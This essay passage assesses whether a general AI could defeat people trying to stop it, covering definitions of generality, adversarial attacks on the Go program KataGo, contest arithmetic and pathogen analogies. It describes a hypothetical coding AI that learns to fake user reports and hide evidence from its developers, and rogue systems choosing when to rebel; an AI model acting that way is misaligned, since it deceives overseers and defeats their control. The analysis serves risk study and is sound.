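A more practical problem with using the definition to judge danger is that it doesn't measure calendar time. OpenAI Five was a very inefficient learner by Chollet's standard, but its 45,000 years of practice took far less time than that. People who change the rules on a hostile system need to know how many days they have before it catches up. An inefficient learner that can practise in thousands of simulations at once might catch up sooner than an efficient one that has to wait for each result.

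### General ability without a general system

General ability may not require a single general system. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a set of services, such as translating languages, proving theorems and designing aircraft, each of which can call on narrower services. The set becomes general once its services include developing new ones. Drexler calls this general capacity "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". In his slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he says that "comprehensive" plays the same role in "comprehensive AI services" as "general" does in AGI.

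In the customs example, an importer would ask for a service that can handle the new procedure. One service would discuss what the importer needs, and others would design and build the product. More services would look for faults, test the product before release, and upgrade it as results came in. The finished customs service would not need to learn while it works.

Whether a self-driving car counts as a learner depends on where an assessor draws the boundary of the system. Drexler expects developers to gather data from many copies of a system, produce an improved version centrally, test it and send it out. A car might therefore learn nothing on the road and still drive better next month, because the learning happens in the development service. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers, and notes that the distinction disappears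 if the developers count as part of the system. An assessor should therefore ask whether the system's improvements come from people, who could refuse to help, or from other machines.

Drexler also denies that a set of services has to behave like one agent with one goal. A translation service has no goal beyond finishing the translation, and competing services may have conflicting aims. If he is right, the standard argument for catastrophe applies less directly, because it begins with systems that pursue goals. He still thinks services could be dangerous, since bad actors could use them and they could make dangerous agents easier to build. His picture of largely separate systems now fits somewhat less well, because a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakens the case that developers will avoid general systems, but it doesn't show that developers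 need them.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a network that nobody designs as a whole. They suggest that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
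3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce the report although none of its members can do so alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to create many such groups, because the best models are too expensive for most jobs and cheaper specialists are often good enough. Shared communication standards help agents find one another and pass work along. General ability might build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. It might also appear without a coordinator, if agents can buy the skills they lack from other agents. If people did some of the work, the network could still count as AGI in a weaker sense, provided it set the objectives and gave people only narrow tasks.

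The financial report shows a group outdoing its members, but it is poor evidence of general intelligence. Someone could plan all four steps in advance, and the group would then be a stock of skills spread over several machines. Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a patchwork AGI partly by checking whether the network routinely solves problems that no member can, across enough kinds of thinking. A large enough set of prepared procedures could also pass that test. They also propose measuring how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, which seems better because it measures how the network acquires skills.

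Coordination may also be harder than the example suggests. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with a toy model in which a system has three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the three scores multiplied together. Suppose that these three systems take equal effort to build:

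- (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000
- (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000
- (100, 5, 5), with a power of 2,500

The specialist is then the best one to build, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* then gives an example in which combining a (100, 5, 5) system with a (5, 100, 5) system yields only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the 2,500 of either specialist alone. Combining them without loss would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. The figures are invented, but they show how much the power of a combined system depends on whether specialists can work together.

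A commenter on the post gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to divide their time between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Specialists can advise on each task, but someone still has to weigh the tasks against one another. A coordinator that could do this for any unfamiliar project would need much of the general intelligence that the network was supposed to do without. Market prices could replace some of this weighing, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues take markets of agents seriously.

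### Are humans general?

Some critics argue that human-level general intelligence is a confused idea because humans are not general either. The technology writer Kelly (2017) claims in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would rank squirrels above people. He compares thinking to physical work, where machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

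*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes comparing overall intelligence meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the reply's author at all of them, and so is plainly a better centre fielder. One commenter objects that people know the component skills of baseball but have no such list for intelligence. Lacking that list makes the comparison difficult in practice, but not meaningless.

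Kelly's comparison with physical machines is also not very reassuring. A person fighting an excavator, a drone and a lorry is not much safer just because they are separate machines.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv renewed this criticism. They argue that evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival, and that people can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with a cheap computer program, and people call him brilliant only because other people are worse.

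Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every environment a computer could simulate. He argued that human brains are "extremely general" because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

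Hassabis and Goldfeder and colleagues disagree less than it appears. Hassabis is right that general intelligence doesn't have to be universal, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that abilities under ideal conditions are a poor guide to what anyone can do in limited time. Chollet had already taken a position between theirs in 2019, when he called humans general only in a limited sense. He compared the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savannah and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but can't survive on Venus.

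The limited sense is enough to judge an AGI threat. People can move a contest only to environments where they can act. They will not challenge a hostile machine to navigate in four dimensions or to predict the behaviour of a random computer program, because they would fail at these tasks too. To keep defeating human opposition, a system therefore needs to cover only the environments that people can use.

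Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning the ability to adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. Such a system would have almost the same abilities that make an AGI threat possible. Even if they are right that "general" is the wrong word for it, changing the name would not make it less dangerous.

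### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The critics also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that any two methods of solving problems perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A small example shows why. A dealer lays three cards face down, each red or black, so there are eight possible rows. The dealer turns over the first two cards, and the player has to guess the colour of the third.

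One player always guesses that the third card will match the second, and another always guesses that it won't. Each possible pair of first cards can be followed by red or black, and any guess is right in one of those two rows. There are four such pairs, so both players are right in four of the eight rows, as is a player with any other rule, however clever.

The result depends on counting all eight rows equally. If the third card matches the second 80% of the time, the first player will be right 80% of the time and the second player 20%. The real world has patterns too, and Chollet points out that the problems that matter in our universe are not an even sample of every conceivable problem. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the theorem in a similar way, by giving simple environments more weight.

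The theorems rule out a system that beats every alternative in all possible environments, but not one that beats humans in every environment humans care about. For this reason, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls them uninteresting as they stand, although its author suspects that some more restrictive result might be true and that high performance in many areas at once might be very hard to achieve.

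Goldfeder and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that, with a fixed amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same energy over many. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. This is plausible for those two tasks but less convincing for tasks that have something in common, such as writing contracts and negotiating them, because what a system learns from one may help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they conflict, so the effect of breadth has to be measured case by case.

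*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly and to Erik Hoel, who developed Kelly's argument. The essay adds that many human trade-offs come from biology. Larger brains need more energy and have to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would start to misfire at random. A machine has other limits, but we have no reason to expect them to fall exactly at the human level. It might also switch off one way of thinking while it uses another, which people can do only clumsily. The essay makes a good case that trade-offs don't protect people, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine.

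Comparing general systems with specialists may also be the wrong way to judge the threat, because a general system only has to beat the people who are trying to stop it. It doesn't have to be better at protein folding than the best specialist, and it probably won't be.

### Do abilities rise together?

If one general ability lies behind many successes, systems that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's results on apparently unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, and he proposed a single underlying factor, known as *g*. The essay on organic lunches uses the same correlations against Hoel, since abilities that traded off against one another should not be positively correlated.

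Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI models by giving many models many tests. They then calculate how much of the variation in scores a single number for each model could explain. If there are *n* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the largest possible share is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.8, one factor explains 82% of the variation in scores. With a correlation of 0.5 it explains 55%, and with no correlation it still explains 10%, because one factor can always account for one of the ten tests.

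If one factor explained most of the differences in scores, that would show that the scores rise together, but not why. Among a hundred smartphones made over fifteen years, the newer ones play better chess, recognize speech better and find routes faster, largely because they have faster chips. One factor might explain most of the differences between these phones, but none of them can learn a new task. Similarly, AI models might improve on many tests at once because their developers had more computing power and prepared them for all of those tests. Chollet warns that developers know the tasks in most collections of tests in advance, so adding more such tasks still measures skill rather than the ability to learn new tasks.

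The general factor of human intelligence, *g*, also has limits. Chollet observes that scores on tests of running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws would also correlate and produce a general factor of fitness. Yet a very fit person would still drown in the middle of the Atlantic. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes *g* as a correlation between specialised parts of the human mind and adds that AI systems need not have it.

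A common factor would be better evidence of generality if it appeared among models of similar age and size, on tests that neither the models nor their developers had seen. Better still, researchers could train a model on one task and measure whether it then learned an unrelated one faster. Even a strong common factor would leave out some of what an assessor needs to know, because one model can still do some jobs much better than others, as OpenAI's agents do within the company.

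### Logic and practice

Wide success does not entail a single general intelligence. A big enough stock of prepared responses could win in every environment on a list, however long the list is. A network could also be generally intelligent as a whole even if none of its members is. Nor does general intelligence entail wide success, since a capable learner that has only just started may not have succeeded at anything yet.

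How often wide success and general intelligence coincide depends on the kind of system. In people they nearly always do, because a person who is good at many unrelated things had to learn them. In conventional software, such as the apps on a phone, they almost never do. Language models fall somewhere in between. Training on very broad material has given them some abilities that nobody planned, but developers also prepare them heavily for tasks that people are likely to test. These cases differ too much for one overall percentage to be meaningful. Wide success is good evidence of generality unless somebody prepared the system for the environments in which it succeeded, in which case the evidence is weak.

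A system that turns out to be a network of specialists may be as dangerous as a single learner. If it can get a new specialist built within an hour, it may follow people into a new environment as quickly as a single learner could. But it depends on its coordinator, its communication links and whoever supplies the specialists, and people may be able to cut these off.

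## Testing whether people can move the contest to where the system loses

The main argument against alarm is that a system that wins only in some environments will lose in others, so people can beat it by moving the contest to one where it loses. Cutting a network of specialists off from its suppliers is one such move.

The argument works for a chess engine, which anyone in the room can unplug, but its second step is easy to accept too quickly. Almost every system is very bad at something, but most of these weaknesses are of no use to its opponents. Ticket bots, which buy up concert tickets faster than fans can, show why an assessor has to check whether opponents can use a system's weaknesses.

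Moving the contest to a system's weakness helps people only if that weakness affects the outcome. A ticket-buying bot cannot sing, but outsinging it doesn't get anyone a ticket. It also cannot stand in a queue, which matters if the venue sells its tickets at a window.

People also have to reach the new environment in time. If the online sale is over in four minutes and the venue needs two days to open a box office, moving sales to the box office helps only with the next concert.

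Moving the contest also has drawbacks. Fans who live 300 miles away cannot queue at a ticket window, and the venue has to pay someone to sit behind it. If the drawbacks are worse than losing, people probably won't move the contest, or they will try it for a while and give up.

Finally, the system may be able to follow people or stop them from leaving. The bot's owner can pay students to stand in the queue, and a large enough reseller might have a contract that forbids the venue from selling tickets any other way.

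### The Go experiments

The best experimental evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid of lines. The empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty captures the group. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest freely available Go program and easily beats the best human players. It combines a neural network with search, and its strength depends on the number of "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. A few hundred visits are enough to make it superhuman.

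In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary program against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

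The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. But when they repeated the training, a new adversary found a completely different weakness.

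The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on good home equipment.

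The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to human amateurs. But it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would beat those amateurs.

People can also use the trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the method for other players. The human starts a small group for the program to surround, keeps the surrounding stones from breaking out, and begins to fill their liberties. Instead of defending, the program often plays elsewhere, making slightly lazy moves like a player who is far ahead.

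The attacker steers the game into positions that KataGo handles badly. Strictly speaking, this doesn't change the environment, since the board and the rules stay the same. Beating KataGo this way is more impressive than unplugging the computer, because KataGo loses at the game it was built to win.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and rings rarely came up in those games. *Go has been un-solved* gives a likely explanation: the network learned a shortcut for counting liberties that works more than 99.9% of the time, and saw too few rings to learn anything better. It also attributes part of the problem to the network's convolutional design, which builds up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods.

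### What the repairs achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

KataGo's developers had already introduced the first defense. From December 2022, they started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing rings. After this change, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same version playing at 4,096 visits.

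For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. If convolutional networks caused the blind spot, the new program shouldn't have had it.

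Each defence still lost to a newly trained attacker:

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in practice, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in practice, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in practice, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
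| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker was nearly useless once the defender searched more deeply, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. But Tseng and colleagues point out that a person who knew how to beat one ring attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all, and KataGo did not generalise in this way. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that ring fights come in an enormous number of kinds, differing in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and much else. An attacker finds one or two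 that work and does not need to find the rest.

The gift attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than a ring. The rule hardly ever matters, but it does in one particular shape. There, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the rule then stops it from taking a stone back. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game that Pelrine won with this attack against KataGo at one visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed, although the program that discovered the attack succeeds at 512. A person may therefore be unable to exploit a real weakness without a machine's help.

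### Applying the checks to Go

The ring attack passes the check on outcomes, since losing a large group usually decides the game. It is less clear whether people could have used it in time. An expert who knows about the weakness can exploit it within a single game, but people had played against KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting it, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Finding it took computing equivalent to one graphics processor running for about 2,200 days, or 14% of what KataGo's training had used. The fair human baseline here is therefore people with a lot of computing power and a copy of the system they are playing against.

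The attackers could also lose as many practice games as they liked with very little consequence, and the frozen copy of KataGo did not learn from them. Even with the game records to study, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one of the later attacks, and someone in a real fight with a hostile system may not get a second attempt.

KataGo cannot learn to handle the new positions by itself; its developers have to retrain it. A system that could retrain itself would be harder to deal with. In the arms race, training the attackers took about 5,100 processor-days and training KataGo to resist them took about 280, so fixing a known weakness took roughly one-eighteenth of the computation needed to find the next one. Each trick might therefore work only briefly against a system that retrains itself. But Tseng and colleagues found another trick for every defence they tested.

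It is uncertain how far this carries over to other systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to make a system robust, because it has few legal moves and KataGo is so far ahead of people. If robustness fails there, it will probably be harder to achieve in the open world. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and mention other training methods that might leave fewer gaps, such as practising against a varied population of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how to find, without training an adversary, settings in which a system plays badly, so finding weaknesses may come to take less effort.

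Adam Gleave, who led the Go research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team now calls such programs "typically superhuman", which seems about right. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist who was not involved, said in the same article that the results might superficially suggest that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time. He thought the more important lesson was that people don't fully understand the systems they build. That also makes the programs' weakness less reassuring, because people can't base plans on a weakness until they know where it is.

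### Repeated contests

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether people can actually move. Suppose that a system wins 95% of contests on its own ground and 10% elsewhere. If people can move a share *m* of the contests, the system's overall rate of winning is

$$0.95\,(1-m) + 0.10\,m$$

Suppose a system wins 95% of contests where it is strong and 10% where it is weak. If people can move 90% of the contests to where it is weak, the system wins 18.5% of them overall (0.095 + 0.09). If they can move only 20%, it wins 78% (0.76 + 0.02), even though its strengths and weaknesses are the same. People need to move about 53% of the contests to win as often as they lose.

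A winning record is good enough if people can recover from their losses. At 18.5%, they would lose about two contests in every ten, which would be an excellent season for a football team. But if any single loss is irreversible, people have to win all ten, and the chance of that is

$$(1 - 0.185)^{10} \approx 0.13$$

So even in the favourable case, people have only about a 13% chance of surviving ten independent contests, and in the unfavourable case about one in four million. If they moved every contest, their chance would still be only 35%, because the system wins 10% of the time even where it is weak. To have a 90% chance of surviving all ten, people would have to reduce the system's chance of winning each contest to about 1%, or avoid most of the contests.

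The figure of 13% assumes that the contests are independent, and it could change a lot if they aren't. An attack that works once may work every time, as the ring attack nearly did against the original KataGo. In the extreme case where the first contest settles the other nine, people's chance of surviving all ten is 81.5%. The 13% may be too high if the system learns from each defeat, which makes later contests harder for people, or too low if people learn faster.

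### Can people win in the long run?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggested that people might keep their advantage over AI in work that takes months or years. They argued that AI does best at short-horizon tasks, which have clear goals and quick feedback. Over longer periods, events become so unpredictable that extra intelligence helps less, and they noted that chief executives are not the people with the highest IQs. In their view, people who use AI for short tasks could therefore compete with an AI that has a long-term plan.

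In reply, one reader agreed that short, well-defined tasks suit AI but found the evidence about executives very weak. Good executives are quite clever even if they are not the cleverest people alive, they have years of experience that an IQ test doesn't measure, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. Companies also pay them a great deal, which suggests their abilities make a difference.

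The same reader's more serious objection was that a system might use its short-term skills to stop people from ever reaching the long run. Suppose a company trains a program to write code and rewards it for good results in the first hour after release. This rewards good code, but also code that hides faults or fakes user reports. When the company discovers a fake weeks later, it trains the program not to do that again. The program may learn not to fake reports, or it may learn to avoid only the fakes that people will eventually notice. In the second case, training on short tasks has produced a long-term goal. The program then needs to be only ordinarily good at long-term planning, because it can use its superhuman short-term skills to hide the evidence.

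Another reader answered that hiding every trace would be extremely hard, and that companies would act once the deception cost them money, as they do with dishonest employees. A third replied that punishment might teach a system to look honest, and that most of the harm might fall on people outside the company, as it does with carbon emissions. The comparison with employees is convincing when the damage shows up quickly in the company's own accounts, but much less so when it comes late or falls on others.

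A physicist who blogs as titotal argues that an AGI would have flaws in areas nobody built it for, such as taking over the planet. Developers remove the flaws that interfere with a system's main work and tend to miss the rest. Bobby Fischer similarly believed in absurd conspiracy theories that did no harm to his chess. An AGI's human opponents could also fight without computers or electricity, and they could delete it at any time until it openly rebelled.

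A commenter replied that companies will train AI systems in many of the skills that conquest requires, including strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering and management of large organisations. Running a multinational company has much more in common with controlling people than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories. This seems right about the separate skills, but it doesn't show that a system could combine them well against opponents trying to destroy it, which most businesses don't have to practise.

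Another commenter doubted that any one system would be best at all these skills. Specialists would probably beat it at each of them, as they do among humans, and a rogue system's chances depend on its abilities relative to everyone else's, including other AI systems. This is a good point if the other systems side with humans. The first reader, replying to Barak and Edelman, raised the possibility that they won't, since people might depend on AI to contain AI, and the defending systems might share the attacker's faults.

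Later evidence has weakened Barak and Edelman's argument without refuting it. As measured by METR's time horizons, AI models went during 2026 from completing tasks that take people a few hours to completing technical jobs that take about a working week, so people can no longer count on beating AI at a task just because it takes longer than an afternoon. But a week is much shorter than the years over which governments and companies plan, and the models' weaker results on tasks that call for judgement fit their argument fairly well.

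The same evidence supports the reply to titotal to the extent that a takeover would need skill in software and research. But the results are uneven, which supports titotal's prediction that flaws would remain outside the areas developers concentrate on. None of these tests measures whether a system could defeat people trying to stop it.

### When the argument fails

Moving the contest doesn't help if people cannot leave the environment. They can give up Go, for example, but not food. In many cases leaving is possible but gets harder over time. A hospital that uses one AI system for prescriptions, records and staffing could go back to paper this year, at some risk to its patients. In ten years, perhaps nobody who works there will remember how the paper system worked.

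The argument also fails if the system chooses where to compete. In the Go experiments, the attackers chose which weakness to attack and KataGo had to respond. *Position* (2025) describes the same imbalance in the security of machine-learning models generally, where defences tend to counter particular attacks but an attacker needs only one undefended route. A hostile system that strikes first would have the attacker's advantage over people. In the calculation above, *m* would then be close to zero and the system would win nearly 95% of the time. Being able to delete a system before it rebels is also less useful if the system can choose when to rebel and gives no warning.

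A single loss that people can't recover from would also defeat the argument, because they couldn't use what they learned from it. titotal expects that early rogue systems will attack too soon and fail, and that people will respond with better security and more safety research. A critic objects that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. titotal answers that each failed attempt makes the next one harder, so people win if the difficulty rises faster than the systems' abilities. This is a reasonable hope if people survive the early attempts and learn the right lessons from them. But one participant in the debate over Barak and Edelman's essay expected that even after an AI had tried to take over the world and killed people, the response would be a few days of headlines, some political squabbling, and repairs for the specific things that had gone wrong. The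 first repairs to KataGo also addressed specific failures, and each time the next attacker found another way to win.

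## A worked case: pathogens and invading species

Wild viruses evolve without anyone training them, unlike the programs that researchers trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. A virus makes copies of itself, the copies differ slightly, and those that spread best become the most common. This process has produced pathogens (viruses, bacteria, fungi and other agents of disease) that defeat far more intelligent hosts. Nobody thinks a virus has general intelligence, so the assessor's second question is easy to answer here, and the verdict depends on the other four.

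### Smallpox

Smallpox succeeded against humans inside their bodies and along the routes by which they came into close contact. It infected people whose immune systems had never encountered it, and the more severe form killed roughly three in ten of those who caught it. It is usually estimated to have killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician Sotos (2021) attributes the fall of the Aztec civilisation to smallpox, although Spanish soldiers also played a large part.

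The virus did badly outside those environments. It could not reach anyone who stayed away from patients, and it had no animal host while people protected themselves. Its rash made patients easy to find, and those who survived were usually immune for life. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in which teams searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A laboratory outbreak in Birmingham killed one more person in 1978, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

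The eradication campaign moved the contest to an environment where success depended on lists, refrigerators and travel budgets. Smallpox's success in the body gave it no advantage there. But people could move the contest in principle long before they managed it everywhere. Eradication was declared 184 years after Jenner's vaccine, and everyone smallpox killed in the twentieth century died more than a hundred years after that vaccine.

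Eradication is also rare. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry points out that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated after centuries of effort. (Rinderpest, a cattle disease, is a second if animal diseases are included.) A virus that persisted in bats, or spread for a week before causing symptoms, would have been much harder to eradicate.

For humanity as a whole, smallpox meets the definition of limited harm because people stopped it and the species recovered, though "limited" is a terrible word for 300 million deaths. For the Aztecs, who had no vaccine and whose state never recovered, it was a catastrophe, even though the virus had no general competence. The classification differs because the virus faced different opponents.

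### The arithmetic of an epidemic

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, *R*₀, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If *R*₀ is 3, one case leads to three new cases, then nine, and about 59,000 in the tenth round of infection.

The growth slows as the disease runs out of people to infect. Suppose that nobody does anything about it, and that by the end it has infected a share *z* of the population. Each of those people had enough contact with others to infect *R*₀ of them, so the average person had *R*₀ × *z* dangerous contacts. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of having none is *e* to the power of −*R*₀*z*. Only people who had none escaped infection, which gives the standard final-size equation:

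$$1 - z = e^{-R_0 z}$$

With *R*₀ = 3, the solution is *z* ≈ 0.94. As a check, 3 × 0.94 is 2.82, and *e* to the power of −2.82 is 0.06, which is the share that escaped. If people cut their contacts from the start, the reproduction number falls in proportion:

| Cut in contacts | Reproduction number | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 94% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 31% |
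| 70% | 0.9 | The outbreak shrinks and dies out |

If each case causes an average of 0.9 new ones, a hundred cases lead to 90, then 81, then about 73, and the whole series adds up to 1,000. The virus infects cells as well as before, but the outbreak dies out because the virus reaches too few people.

If people wait two more rounds before they cut contacts, however, the hundred cases become 900, and the total from then on is 9,000 instead of 1,000. They also have to keep contacts low, because if everyone goes back to normal while most people are still susceptible, the reproduction number returns to nearly 3 and the epidemic starts again. A vaccine solves this problem, because fully protecting 70% of people lowers the reproduction number as much as cutting contacts by 70%, and the protected people can go back to normal.

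The equation assumes that everyone mixes at random, which overstates the spread in a real population of households and villages. Even so, it leaves 6% of people uninfected when nobody resists. In a world of eight billion, that is nearly 500 million survivors, even if the disease kills everyone it infects. An ordinary contagious disease could therefore wreck a civilisation much more easily than it could kill every human being. This conclusion assumes that the pathogen can reach people only through other people.

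### Rabbits and myxoma virus

European settlers brought rabbits to Australia in the mid-1800s. The rabbits were extremely good at eating and breeding, and they ruined crops, competed with livestock and eliminated native plants and animals. People were losing to the rabbits on farmland, so the authorities turned to disease. In 1950, they released myxoma virus, which causes only a mild skin tumour in its natural South American host but was new to European rabbits. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the virus cut rabbit numbers by more than 90%.

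The first strain of myxoma virus released in Australia killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, and over five years it spread across their whole range there. But it killed them in 10 to 12 days, and the virus travels mostly on the mouthparts of mosquitoes and fleas that bite infected skin, so a rabbit that lived longer could pass the virus to more insects. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly weaker strains dominated within two years, even though the authorities kept releasing lethal virus.

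These "weaker" strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports fatality rates of 70–95% for most of the weakened strains that replaced the original. Even so, these lower rates mean many more survivors. Of 1,000 infected rabbits, 2 survive at 99.8% fatality, 50 at 95%, and 300 at 70%.

The rabbits were changing too, so a falling death rate in the wild might mean a milder virus or tougher rabbits. Frank Fenner and his colleagues therefore tested wild viruses on laboratory rabbits, which had not been through the epidemics. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes the resulting scale, from grade I, which kills essentially every laboratory rabbit, to grade V, which kills fewer than half. To measure the rabbits' resistance, researchers infected wild rabbits with one standard strain.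 The death rate fell with each successive annual outbreak.

This was natural selection. The rabbits that survived produced the next generation, and a generation takes only about a year. The rabbits' growing resistance then changed which strains of the virus spread best. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* notes that grade IV strains had the advantage in laboratory rabbits, but the deadlier grade III strains predominated in the field, most likely because wild rabbits had become resistant. Diseases don't necessarily become milder over time, because selection favours whichever strains spread best.

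Myxoma did limited harm to the rabbits, in the sense that the population survived and adapted. The virus had been a very effective countermeasure for the people who released it, and it became less effective without the rabbits planning any response. Boudry, drawing on Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes the general problem that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving organism favours the variants that get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

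Humans would be unwise to count on evolving resistance as the rabbits did. Resistance was appearing in rabbits within two years, or about two generations, but two human generations take around half a century. People facing a new disease have to rely on quarantine, medicine and vaccines, which, when used, protect people much faster than evolving resistance would.

### The fungus that kills frogs

Boudry argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that arms races in nature seldom end in permanent victory. The worst known exception is a chytrid fungus that infects the skin of amphibians. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to the decline of 501 species, including 90 they presumed extinct.

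In 2020, Max Lambert and colleagues challenged the count, arguing that the data and methods behind it were deficient and that it remained unclear which species the fungus had harmed, and how many. Scheele and colleagues replied that the critics had considered too narrow a range of evidence, and stood by the figure of 501. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) had already given grounds for doubt. Among the threatened and extinct species that the international Red List described as at risk from the disease, researchers had confirmed that the fungus caused disease in only 14%. Assessors had listed many of the others as a precaution.

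It is hard to prove directly what killed a species that disappeared before anyone tested it, so the exact totals are less certain than the fungus's ability to destroy whole populations. *Witnessing extinction in real time*, a field biologist's memoir, describes returning to a protected forest in December 1996. The weather was perfect for frogs, but some died in the researchers' hands, and over the following weeks the team found dozens dead or dying. The team later learned that the fungus had infected the frogs. The habitat was intact, so losing the forest could not explain these deaths.

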